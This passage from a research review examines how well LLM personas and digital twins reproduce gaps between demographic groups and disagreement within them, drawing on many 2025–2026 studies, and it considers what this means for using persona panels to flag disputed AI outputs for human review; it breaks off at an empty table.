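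The survey average is harder to beat for some kinds of group than for others. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures this by the number of group members a researcher would have to poll to estimate the group's answer as accurately as the survey average does. That number was 11 for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and 36 for twenty groups in the General Social Survey. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a poll of 11 people is typically off by about 15 percentage points and a poll of 36 by about 8. The party groups are thus roughly twice as far from the survey average as the other groups, so a persona has more room to improve on the average when it represents one of them.

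A team that uses personas instead of surveying people won't have the survey average. The comparison is still a fair test of what a demographic profile adds, because the profile is meant to show how a group differs from everyone else.

### What changes when a profile enters the prompt

Occhipinti and colleagues measured that addition directly. They used 43,402 judgments by 971 annotators, who had rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. Each of 23 open models rated every text without a profile and again with one, and the researchers compared both results with the ratings from the group in the profile:

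Effect of the profile = similarity with the profile − similarity without it

Similarity is a score s from 0 to 1, derived from the earth mover's distance. A positive effect means the profile brought the model closer to the group. An effect of 0.01 is equivalent to moving 4% of the ratings one step along the five-point scale.

Without a profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated annotators, a bias that profiles could correct. Adding profiles brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the groups named in the profiles. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

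The average effect of profiles on instruction-tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles moved these models' ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, but further from those of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The losses were largest for offensiveness ratings, where the effect was −0.074 for Black annotators and −0.087 for Black women. Telling a model to answer as a Black woman therefore moved its ratings further from Black women's, equivalent to about 35% of the ratings moving one step further away.

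Larger models did not respond to profiles any better. Among the instruction-tuned models, the correlation between model size and overall similarity to annotators was 0.85. Across all 23 models, the correlation between size and the effect of a profile was 0.016.

The problem was partly that profiles raised offensiveness ratings too much. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the average for all annotators, while the Black profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments only 0.003 above the average, but the woman profile raised ratings by 0.039. The models rated comments as if women took more offense than men, which wasn't true of these annotators.

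However, a profile can make a model's ratings more accurate even when the model has learned nothing about the group. Without profiles, the models gave emails an average politeness rating of 0.38, while people gave them 0.58. Almost any profile raised the ratings, which brought them closer to people's. But only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from everyone else.

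Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes any shift common to both. The table shows these differences, calculated from the average shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues report. A plus sign means that the first group gives higher ratings.

| Gap | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
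| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

The instruction-tuned models exaggerated the gap between Black and White annotators by half on offensiveness, got it almost exactly right on intimacy and reversed it on politeness. Only the question changed between these tests, while the models, the profiles and the method of reading out answers stayed the same. The real gaps are all small, and the largest, 0.070, is less than a third of a step on the five-point scale.

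Occhipinti and colleagues count the Asian profile as a failure on politeness because it raised ratings, although Asian annotators rate emails as less polite than others do. But the White profile raised ratings even more, so a team that compared the two profiles would have seen roughly the correct difference between the groups, which the Asian profile's ratings alone would not have shown.

Base models matched the Black–White gap on offensiveness well, which supports Kang's view that instruction tuning causes much of the damage. But they made both gaps on intimacy too small and reversed the Black–White gap on politeness. Some of their improvement on offensiveness came from profiles lowering ratings that had been too high for everyone. Profiles also raised the base models' similarity scores by only 0.014 on average, while instruction-tuned models without profiles were already 0.077 ahead. A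 developer who wants the most accurate ratings would usually do better to use an instruction-tuned model without a profile.

### Which differences digital twins keep

Digital twins are based on more information than a label. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Yen and Ku (2026) gave 11 open models eight of a person's earlier survey answers and 15 demographic facts, then asked them to predict the person's answers to other questions. The people came from two American surveys, one of 1,000 respondents on economic inequality and one of 1,513 on national identity.

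The researchers counted a gap between two groups as real if it was at least 5 percentage points and too large to be due to chance. They found 1,281 such gaps in the inequality survey and 1,268 in the identity survey. A model reproduced a gap if its simulated gap passed the same test in the same direction, reversed it if the simulated gap passed in the opposite direction, and otherwise missed it.

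On the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 22.6% of the real gaps when given only earlier answers. When also given the demographic facts, it reproduced 41.8% but still missed 55%. About one in nine of the simulated gaps that passed the test pointed the wrong way. On both surveys, the typical simulated gap was 0.21 times the size of the real one.

Eight answers and a profile gave the twins enough information about each person to do better at reproducing gaps between groups. Wang, Yen and Ku trained an ordinary statistical model on other respondents' answers to each question and gave it the same facts about each person. It reproduced 82% of the gaps in the inequality survey, typically at 0.74 times their real size. This is a demanding comparison, because the statistical model needs human answers to the question it predicts, which a team with a new question doesn't have.

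The twins reproduced gaps between groups much better for people's circumstances than for their attitudes. The researchers divided the inequality survey into questions about circumstances, such as savings and debts, and questions about attitudes, such as what the government should do. The median language model reproduced 76% of the gaps in circumstances and 22% of the gaps in attitudes. The statistical model also did worse on attitudes, but the difference was much smaller, at 92% and 77%. Even among real attitude gaps of 20 points or more, the median language model reproduced only 34%.

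Whether a chatbot's reply is offensive or should be sent at all is a question about attitudes, so the lower figures are more relevant to oversight. They are still indirect evidence, because nobody in either survey rated an AI system's output.

Several of the failures would have changed a survey's conclusions. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a priority for the federal government, but in seven of the 11 models the two groups were within 5 points of each other. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so. Across all attitude questions in that survey, the typical simulated gap between religious groups was zero.

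Larger models did better here, unlike in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues. In each of the five model families tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the gaps. The two results are compatible, because a larger model may make better use of a person's earlier answers but not of a label. The best models, including three commercial ones tested separately, still reproduced only about 60% of the gaps in the inequality survey.

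The Pew Research Center reached a different conclusion about the direction of the error. It built digital twins of members of its survey panel from their profiles and earlier answers, then had the twins complete new questionnaires. Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. In a companion report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), they conclude that twins estimate the public mood poorly and are especially prone to error about Republicans and Black adults.

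### Ruling out cheaper explanations

Even when simulated gaps between groups match real ones, the match may not come from the individual's earlier answers. Wang, Yen and Ku tested this by keeping each person's earlier answers but replacing their demographic profile with that of another respondent chosen at random. If the twins relied on the earlier answers, the gaps should have followed people's real attributes, but they mostly followed the profile in the prompt. In the inequality survey, the simulated answers reproduced 36% of the real gaps when grouped by the profile shown, but only 12% when grouped by people's real attributes.

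For example, people earning $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. Under the swapped profiles, twins labeled with those two incomes differed by 51 points. When the researchers sorted the same answers by people's real incomes, the difference was 2 points.

Developers often check personas by testing whether they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass that check by repeating what people commonly write about a group, so passing is weak evidence that the persona will be accurate on questions where the group's view is unfamiliar or surprising.

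Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, set out a wider range of such explanations. They gave a small vision model, Qwen2-VL 7B, the profiles of real people who had rated photographs and paintings, and had it rate the same images as each of them. Before crediting the personas, a team would have to rule out these possibilities:

- The agreement comes from correcting the model's use of the rating scale. After the same correction, the model with no persona predicted photographs' average ratings better than the personas did.
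- The personas match the particular people whose profiles the model received, and not the wider group. On paintings, agreement about gaps between nationalities fell from 0.121 to 0.021 when the researchers scored the personas against other raters of the same nationalities.
- The model applies the same gap to every item.
- The wording of the prompt produces the difference. One prompt told the model to let a viewer's attributes affect "how critical or generous" the viewer was.
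- The gain comes from choosing the best of several results. When personas suggested edits to photographs, a scoring program picked the best of 30 attempts, and a fixed instruction did about as well as the personas.

The possibility of a constant gap matters most for group differences. Let p be the simulated gap on an item and q the real gap. The researchers measured agreement as

Agreement = Σpq / √(Σp² × Σq²), summed over all items

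Suppose the real gaps on three images are 9, 10 and 11 points, and the simulated gaps are 6, 5 and 4. The agreement is 148/√(77 × 302), or 0.97, mostly because both sets of gaps are positive. Subtracting each set's average leaves −1, 0 and 1 for people and 1, 0 and −1 for the personas, and the agreement becomes −1. The personas correctly show which group gives higher ratings, but they reverse the order of the images from smallest gap to largest.

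The study's strongest result came from comparing how people with different levels of interest in art rated paintings. Agreement was 0.229, close to the researchers' estimated maximum of 0.262. It fell to 0.032 once they removed the average gap between the groups' ratings, so the model had mainly picked up that people who are interested in art rate paintings more highly.

The low figure doesn't show that the personas missed anything, though. When the researchers split the human raters into two halves, the halves did not agree on which paintings had larger gaps than usual either. As far as this many raters could show, the real gap was close to constant. A fairer criticism is that personas aren't needed to find a constant gap, since a simple table of gaps, measured on other raters and other images, matched or beat them on seven of eight tests.

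On one set of photographs, the personas also reversed the real gaps. Among real viewers, those aged 21 to 25 and amateur photographers were the harshest raters, but the model's ratings rose steadily with age and experience. A separate program could still predict a persona's level of photographic experience from its written comments, scoring 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Convincing comments are therefore not good evidence that a persona's ratings are accurate.

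This was a small, older model that always gave its likeliest answer, and people's taste in images may be harder to predict than their views on harm. So the numbers may not carry over to a panel that reviews chatbot replies, but the same checks apply there.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether the groups of people that differ most also differ most when simulated. They defined groups by up to four attributes and measured how far apart each pair was in political opinions, answers to moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and liking for the look of websites. For pairs that differed greatly, the correlation between the human distances and the distances between the matching personas ranged from −0.37, for GPT-4o on websites, to 0.30, for a small base model on political opinions.

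Picking only the pairs that differ greatly makes the low correlations less damning than they look. Let r be the correlation across all pairs, and u the spread of human distances among the chosen pairs as a fraction of the spread among all pairs. If the relationship is a straight line, the correlation among the chosen pairs will be about

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r at 0.7 and u at 0.3, this is 0.28. So a model that ranked all pairs fairly well might still have scored no better than the best model did. Groups defined by four attributes may also contain few people, so chance may have put some pairs among the most distant. But this kind of selection pulls a correlation toward zero without making it negative, so the clearly negative results are harder to explain this way.

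### Compression in one study, exaggeration in another

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how researchers turn a model's output into a group's answer. Suppose each Democratic twin gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and each Republican twin 40%. Averaging the probabilities produces a gap of 20 points. If researchers instead record each twin's most likely answer, all the Democrats answer yes and all the Republicans no, and the gap is 100 points. Wang, Yen and Ku averaged probabilities and found gaps that were too small. Taking one definite answer from each twin would tend to produce larger gaps, along with the nearly universal answers that Pew observed.

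That can't be the whole explanation, because Occhipinti and colleagues also used probabilities and found compression, exaggeration and reversal in the same models. Another possible cause, suggested by the label-swapping test, is that a model's gap depends mainly on what its training text associates with a label. The gap would then be too large where the association is stronger than the real difference, as with women and offensive comments. It would be too small where people in a group share a view that little text connects with the label, which may be what happened with race and the priority of reducing inequality. Nobody has measured these associations in the training text, so this is a hypothesis, but it would explain why the direction of the error changes with the topic.

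Consistent with this account, *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that personas predicted people's answers better on questions where answers varied widely than on questions where most people agreed. Without a persona, models did better on questions where most people agreed. One possible reason is that a label pushes the model toward a difference whether or not one exists. There were exceptions, such as the Llama models on one German survey.

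The amount of detail in a profile also matters. In Chae and colleagues' study, country-only personas exaggerated the differences between countries and detailed ones compressed them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' internal representations, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each persona's answers. In one 72-billion-parameter model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38, when profiles gave only age and gender, to 5.90 with the richest profiles. This is only suggestive, because distances between internal representations don't directly measure how much the answers differ. But when Wang, Yen and Ku added facts from real people's records, the share of gaps that the models reproduced nearly doubled.

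Researchers also disagree about which attributes and groups models handle worst. Income was among the best attributes in the study by Wang, Yen and Ku, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that adding income or political identity to a profile often made it less accurate. They got better results from adding education for political questions and gender for moral dilemmas. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites one study in which models were less accurate about older people, most clearly in Chile, and another in which they often misportrayed Generation Z. It also warns that a check on one version of a model may not hold for the next, even if the name stays the same.

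A team therefore has to measure the error for its own groups and kind of question, rather than use a correction from the literature, such as doubling every gap between religious groups.

### Where personas did well

In the inequality survey, personas reproduced gaps between income groups best. The simulated gaps were 0.71 times their real size, and fewer than one in ten of those that passed the researchers' test were in the wrong direction. Large gaps in people's circumstances were even easier to reproduce, and the median model captured 92% of those that were at least 20 points. These differences follow closely from a person's income, age or education, so a model can infer them from the label alone.

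Models can also do better when researchers ask them to estimate a group's judgment, as Amin and colleagues propose, than when they answer as one of its members. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models reproduced groups' distributions reasonably well, and did markedly better when researchers asked for the whole distribution instead of a single answer. The same models were no better than simple baselines at predicting individuals. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* adds that researchers should ask about a group and the whole public in the same call. If a model overstates support by 10 points for both, the difference between the two estimates is still right. In separate calls the errors are less alike, so they cancel less.

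Simulated personas also captured the gap between city and county in the Baltimore study, and the system that simulated Europeans got the direction of most group differences right. Matching the direction is a modest standard, because a simulated gap can have the right direction but only a fifth of the real size.

### Consequences for a substitute and for an alarm

A developer who replaces annotators with demographic personas needs them to reproduce the gap between groups on each kind of judgment, and the evidence is against relying on them for that. The errors would also push decisions in particular directions. If the developer filtered comments using simulated ratings, the woman persona would lead them to remove comments on women's behalf that women don't find more offensive than men do. Black and White Americans would appear to agree on whether reducing inequality should be a government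 priority, so the developer would have no reason to ask them.

Collecting human ratings from each group can correct some of these errors. A constant gap is the easiest to fix because one sample of ratings per group is enough to measure it. The reversals are harder because a correction measured on offensiveness would make politeness ratings worse. Personas are easier to justify when a developer needs only a rough direction on a topic where group differences are large and well known, but that is also where they are least likely to reveal anything new.

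An alarm can still work despite many of these mistakes, including reversed gaps such as the one between Catholics and atheists. A gap that is the same on every item is harmless but doesn't help, because it adds the same amount of persona divergence to every reply and can't move a disputed reply up the list.

The variation between topics is more serious because it changes the order in which outputs reach reviewers. An alarm built from demographic personas would probably send too many comments about gender for review and too few that divide people by religion or ethnic origin. A team could reduce the problem by ranking outputs within each topic, so that exaggerated gaps in one topic don't displace outputs from the others. This would still miss disputes on which the personas show no gap.

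None of these studies tested perspective personas, and most compared groups' answers to survey questions instead of ranking AI outputs by how much people dispute them.

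## Do personas reproduce the spread of opinion within a group?

Even a panel that got every group gap right could miss most human disagreement, because people who share a demographic profile often disagree with each other. For groups of equal size, the variance of people's ratings divides into two parts:

Total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within the groups

A panel with one persona per group can show only the variance of the group averages. In the table's invented example, two groups of four people rate three replies on a scale from 1 to 5.

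| Reply | Group A | Group B | Variance of the group averages | Variance within groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a developer builds one persona per group, and each persona gives its group's average rating. People disagree most about reply 3 and least about reply 1, but the two personas differ most on reply 1 and agree completely on reply 3. An alarm based on the personas' disagreement would therefore rank the replies in reverse order, even though both averages are correct.

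Most of the variance in real people's opinions usually lies within groups. In the harm ratings that Li, Mire and colleagues collected, annotators' traits explained very little of the variance. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which persona attributes explained less than 10% of the variance in most subjective tasks. To reproduce human disagreement, a panel would need several personas that share a profile but give different answers.

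### When the profile settles the answer

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how strongly a person's profile determines their answers, for both real and simulated people. They took 500 European Social Survey respondents from each of 28 countries and built a persona from each respondent. Each persona listed the respondent's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their answers about 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Two inexpensive 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered 15 attitude questions as each respondent.

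The researchers used a regression to estimate how much of the variance in the answers the profiles could explain. In the table, the variance of the human answers equals 1.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the profile determines a persona's answer much more than it determines the answer of the person described. A check on total variance could miss the problem. Gemini's answers varied 87% as much as people's, but most of that variation came from differences between profiles. The variation that profiles didn't explain was less than a third of the human amount for Gemini and less than a fifth for GPT-5-mini.

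On some questions, the personas disagreed more than people did. When asked whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn, both models gave answers that varied more because of the profile alone than people's answers varied in total. GPT-5-mini relied mostly on what the profile said about following rules. The models tended to give the most weight to the value closest in meaning to the question. For example, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the variance that profiles explained in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change. Among people, it accounted for 25%, and their country mattered more.

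When no value in the profile closely matched the question, the personas' answers could become nearly uniform. GPT-5-mini described 89% of its personas as "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of the real respondents. One in five respondents said they were not at all interested, but only one in a thousand personas did.

People don't always answer consistently, so some of the human variance is noise, but noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in a typical human answer to close the gap with GPT-5-mini. A better objection is that the researchers ran Gemini at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Two people with identical profiles would then get nearly identical simulated answers, whatever the model had learned about how such people differ. This objection doesn't overturn the main finding, because GPT-5-mini ran with its usual randomness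 and left even less variation unexplained.

### Groups that look almost unanimous

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) measured how often a model gives nearly uniform answers within a demographic subgroup. They asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models about abortion and unauthorized immigration for 395 subgroups, each a combination of sex, race, education and religion from the 2020 American National Election Studies. The table shows the share of subgroups in which one answer had more than 95% support.

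| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |

The human percentages overstate real unanimity because the survey's 6,475 respondents came to an average of only about 16 per subgroup, and a subgroup with one respondent is always unanimous. So Llama 70B probably made groups too uniform on abortion as well, even though its figure matches the human one. However, some of the models' apparent unanimity may come from the method. Li, Li and Qiu used the probabilities that models assign to the options, and Meister and colleagues had found that this gives much less accurate distributions than having the model write out percentages.

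Other studies, using different methods and in other countries, also found too little spread in simulated answers. The Pew Research Center's digital twins made some answers look nearly universal. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated samples always understated the variance of answers to the World Values Survey. Even on homosexuality, which the paper describes as the one moral issue still in dispute in Singapore, the simulated answers had only 66% to 70% of the variance of the human answers.

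### Twins with long personal records

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a persona is more individual when it has a long record of one person's answers. The 1,784 participants were Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or how they felt about hiring algorithms. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions.

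The researchers compared the twins with personas that had only 14 demographic facts, with "empty" personas that had no personal information, and with random answers. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the simulated and human answers, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who do the same.

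| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record did not significantly improve accuracy over demographic facts alone, but it helped the model rank people. The correlation was still weak. The empty personas scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.

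Peng and colleagues illustrate how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full-record twins might answer 3 and 5. Every simulated answer is one point off, but only the twins' answers show which person gave the higher rating.

The spread remained too small. Twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on 140 of those the difference was too large to put down to chance. Peng and colleagues identify five distortions:

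- Twins were not individual enough. On average, their answers were 17.5% of the scale away from the empty personas' answers and 25.2% away from those of the people they represented.
- They relied heavily on demographics. Their answers were only 13.2% of the scale away from those of the demographic personas.
- They represented some people better than others. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or political views far from the center, and more accurate for people with moderate habits of religious attendance.
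- Their opinions leaned in particular directions. They trusted other people more than real participants did, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
- They were too knowledgeable and rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly and did not show some common errors in consumer choice.

The twins' favorable view of technology is especially concerning for a team that wants them to judge AI systems. Testing twins on well-known experiments can also make them look more human than they are. Twins strongly favored a preselected option in a classic experiment on default choices but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included the classic result.

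Using a different model didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. The ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 had the highest correlation, at only 0.232.

Part of the weakness comes from the records rather than the models. The researchers trained a statistical model on the same records and other participants' answers to each new question. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins roughly matched this model's correlation when it had answers from 180 people, which makes them useful for a question that nobody has yet asked. But they only matched its accuracy when it had answers from about 75 people.

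### Why accuracy can reward missing spread

The accuracy score that Peng and colleagues use can be higher for twins that all give the same answer than for twins that reproduce the spread of human answers. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Twins that always answer 0.5 are off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. Twins whose answers have exactly the same spread as people's, but are matched to people at random, are off by 0.33 on average and score 0.67.

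Li, Li and Qiu similarly measure accuracy as the chance that a simulated answer matches that of a randomly chosen person in the same subgroup. On abortion, always giving the subgroup's most common answer would score 0.56, while reproducing the subgroup's real distribution would score 0.44. A developer who chose personas by this measure would prefer those that erase minority opinions.

More generally, one answer per person can't be both the best possible guess and a fair sample of what such people think. If the best predictions from a record have a correlation of r with people's answers, and people's answers have a standard deviation of S, then the predictions have a standard deviation of

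Spread of the best predictions = r × S

With a correlation of 0.29, the predictions should vary only 29% as much as people's answers. To match the full human spread, the twins would have to include variation that the record can't predict, which would make each twin less accurate. Low spread can therefore occur even when a model uses a person's record, but it means that a set of best guesses can't show how far people disagree.

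### Opinions that fit together too neatly

How a person's opinions combine across questions also matters. Someone may agree with most conservatives about immigration and with most liberals about taxes. If personas rarely mix views this way, a panel will keep splitting into the same groups, even when it has the right amount of disagreement on each question.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas simulated by 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. A simulated person's opinions were much easier to predict from one another than a real person's. Accounting for demographic traits weakened the links between opinions far more for personas than for people, so the models apparently used those traits to tie opinions together. The models also overemphasized the main division in public opinion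 and missed smaller ones.

Suchecki and Florès found the same thing in Europe. They measured how many independent patterns were needed to describe the answers to their 15 questions. The number would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

In the early test by Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-3's answers were linked to one another slightly less strongly than people's answers were. GPT-3 was a base model, so the contrast fits Kang's argument that instruction tuning narrows the range of voices. But the studies also used different profiles and questions, which could explain some or all of the difference.

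### Where personas come closest

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested personas on a long-running survey of Dutch households. They built personas from answers people gave before 2023 and compared the personas' answers with the same people's later ones. Some personas had only background facts, some also had a written summary of earlier answers, and others had the summary plus the earlier answers most relevant to each new question.

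The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on the survey's regular questions, with 500 respondents. The distance is zero when the simulated and human distributions are identical.

| Information in the prompt | Share of answers matching the person | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and summary | 52.1% | 0.338 |
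| Background, summary and relevant answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The extra information improved the overall distribution much more than it improved predictions about individuals. Distributions were closest for questions about family, politics, values, religion and ethnicity, and less close for personality, leisure and social life. Jia and colleagues suggest that answers on the first set of topics are more stable and easier to infer from background facts or earlier answers.

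Accuracy was fairly even across gender, age and household type. Peng and colleagues found uneven accuracy, but mainly across education, income and political views, so the two results are compatible.

Even the best personas did not reproduce how people differ across the whole survey. Jia and colleagues grouped real respondents with similar answers, then grouped the personas the same way. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the two groupings, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona design scored 0.011 or less, and the best scored 0.133.

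Personas were most accurate when people mostly gave the same answer, and least accurate when answers varied or a respondent had unusual views. This is partly arithmetic, since always guessing the most common answer is right 95% of the time on a question that splits people 95 to 5, but only half the time on one that splits them evenly. The pattern is still a serious limitation for oversight, because a developer who wants pluralistic feedback needs it most on outputs people disagree about.

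### Adding randomness

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to ask the same persona a question repeatedly, but many models give almost the same answer each time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which each persona was asked 100 Pew survey questions, 50 times each. For 57% of persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. Varying the prompt between calls reduced the distance from the human distribution by 21%.

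Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini to answer three times as each of 1,000 personas. Differences between the repeated answers amounted to only 12% of the human variance that profiles left unexplained. For each question, they also removed the three most influential facts from the profile. This cut the variance that came from the profile by about half but added almost no variation among people with the same profile.

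A higher temperature produces more varied answers, but the extra variation doesn't depend on how much people disagree. At temperature T, a model raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model puts 99% on "harmful" for two replies, while people split 98 to 2 on the first and 60 to 40 on the second. At a temperature of 2, the model puts 91% on "harmful" for both, which is too much disagreement about the first reply and still far too little about the second.

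For a yes-or-no judgment, adjusting the temperature can't change which of two replies the model is more certain about, so it can't correct the order in which an alarm ranks them. It may make small differences in certainty easier to see in a few sampled answers.

Random variation also makes twins less like the people they represent. In the European study, GPT-5-mini's answers had 0.615 times the variance of the human answers, and their average correlation with the matching people's answers was 0.26. Adding enough unrelated noise to match the human variance would lower that correlation to about 0.26 × √0.615, or 0.20. The panel's answers would then vary as much as people's answers do, but they would predict less accurately who disagrees.

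### Adding information about people

Real information about individuals can add variation that depends on the person. Interviews and survey answers in Park and colleagues' study restored more than half of the spread that demographic personas lacked. The records in Peng and colleagues' study helped much less. One likely reason is that the records were mostly personality and reasoning tests, while the interviews covered people's views on current issues and the new questions came from a general survey of attitudes.

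More detail helps when it bears on the question. In the Dutch study, relevant earlier answers improved predictions slightly, but Peng and colleagues got about the same results from a summary one-tenth the length of the full record. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) also found little benefit from adding answers. The average distance between the personas' answer distributions and the human ones was 0.184 for personas built from 20% of a survey's questions and 0.183 for those built from 60%. It fell to 0.163 at 80%, but varied considerably between runs.

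In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that more detail can never fully solve the problem, because a persona treats identity as fixed while people behave differently in different situations. They prove, under two assumptions, that fixed personas can't reproduce the part of a population's behavior that is specific to that population and its circumstances. Their proof limits what a long record can achieve, but it doesn't show how much of the missing spread comes from changing situations. The gains in Park and colleagues' study suggest that relevant information can still recover much of the missing spread.

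### Asking for the whole distribution

Instead of sampling individual answers, a developer can ask the model what percentage of a group would give each answer. Researchers at Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, compared this approach with simulating individuals. They surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, then tried to reproduce the results with several kinds of persona. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating all 996 people with demographic personas produced about three times the error of asking the model once for the overall distribution, without any personal information. Simulating individuals can lose a distribution that the model could have estimated directly, since a 60–40 split can disappear when each persona gives only its most likely answer.

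Interview transcripts halved the loss of variance in the Prolific study, but the simulated individuals still did worse than the single request. Asking each persona for a distribution instead of one answer reduced the error by 35% to 48%. No method was as accurate as a second human sample. One of the best methods for identifying the most popular answer was the worst at reproducing the distribution, so a team that checked only the most popular answer could choose the wrong method. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its results agree with those of Meister and colleagues.

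For oversight, a team could ask a model to estimate how each group's ratings of each output would be distributed. Suppose it estimates that 30% of a group would rate a reply 1, 10% would rate it 2, 10% 3, 20% 4 and 30% 5. The average is 3.1 and the variance is 2.7, so the group is deeply divided. A persona that had to give one rating near the average would choose 3, which is among the group's least common ratings. With a distribution for every group, the team could calculate the variance both between group averages and within groups.

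Asking the model for a distribution restores spread more directly than randomness does, because the model can write a wide distribution for a disputed reply and a narrow one for a reply that people agree about. These distributions may be wrong, depending on what the model has learned about each reply, so the team would still have to compare them with human ratings. Separate distributions also don't show which opinions the same people hold. A developer who needs to know why a minority objects, or what else its members believe, would have to ask them.

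## Does disagreement among personas pick out the outputs that people dispute?

Disagreement among perspective personas helps identify comments that people dispute, but it misses many of them. The most direct evidence comes from *Knowing When to Escalate*, in which Wawer and Chudziak compared five personas' verdicts on 1,000 online comments with how much human annotators had disagreed about them. They also tested whether the personas' written reasons could improve the detection of disputed comments.

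### From five verdicts to four states

Wawer and Chudziak call their method Reasoning Trace Divergence Analysis. A reasoning trace here is the explanation a persona writes with its verdict. The method has five steps:

1. Five copies of one model read a comment, under prompts that stress harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.
2. Each copy writes down how it interprets the comment, which considerations matter and how it weighs them, then votes to keep or remove the comment.
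3. A second program turns each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scores the similarity of all ten possible pairs. The average of the ten scores is the panel's similarity.
4. If at least four of the five votes match, the panel counts as agreeing. Only a 3–2 vote counts as disagreement.
5. If the average similarity is at least 0.72, the reasons count as similar.

Each comment falls into one of four states, depending on the votes and the reasons. The table shows the number of comments in each state and how much people disagreed about them. Human disagreement is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

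| Votes | Reasons | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
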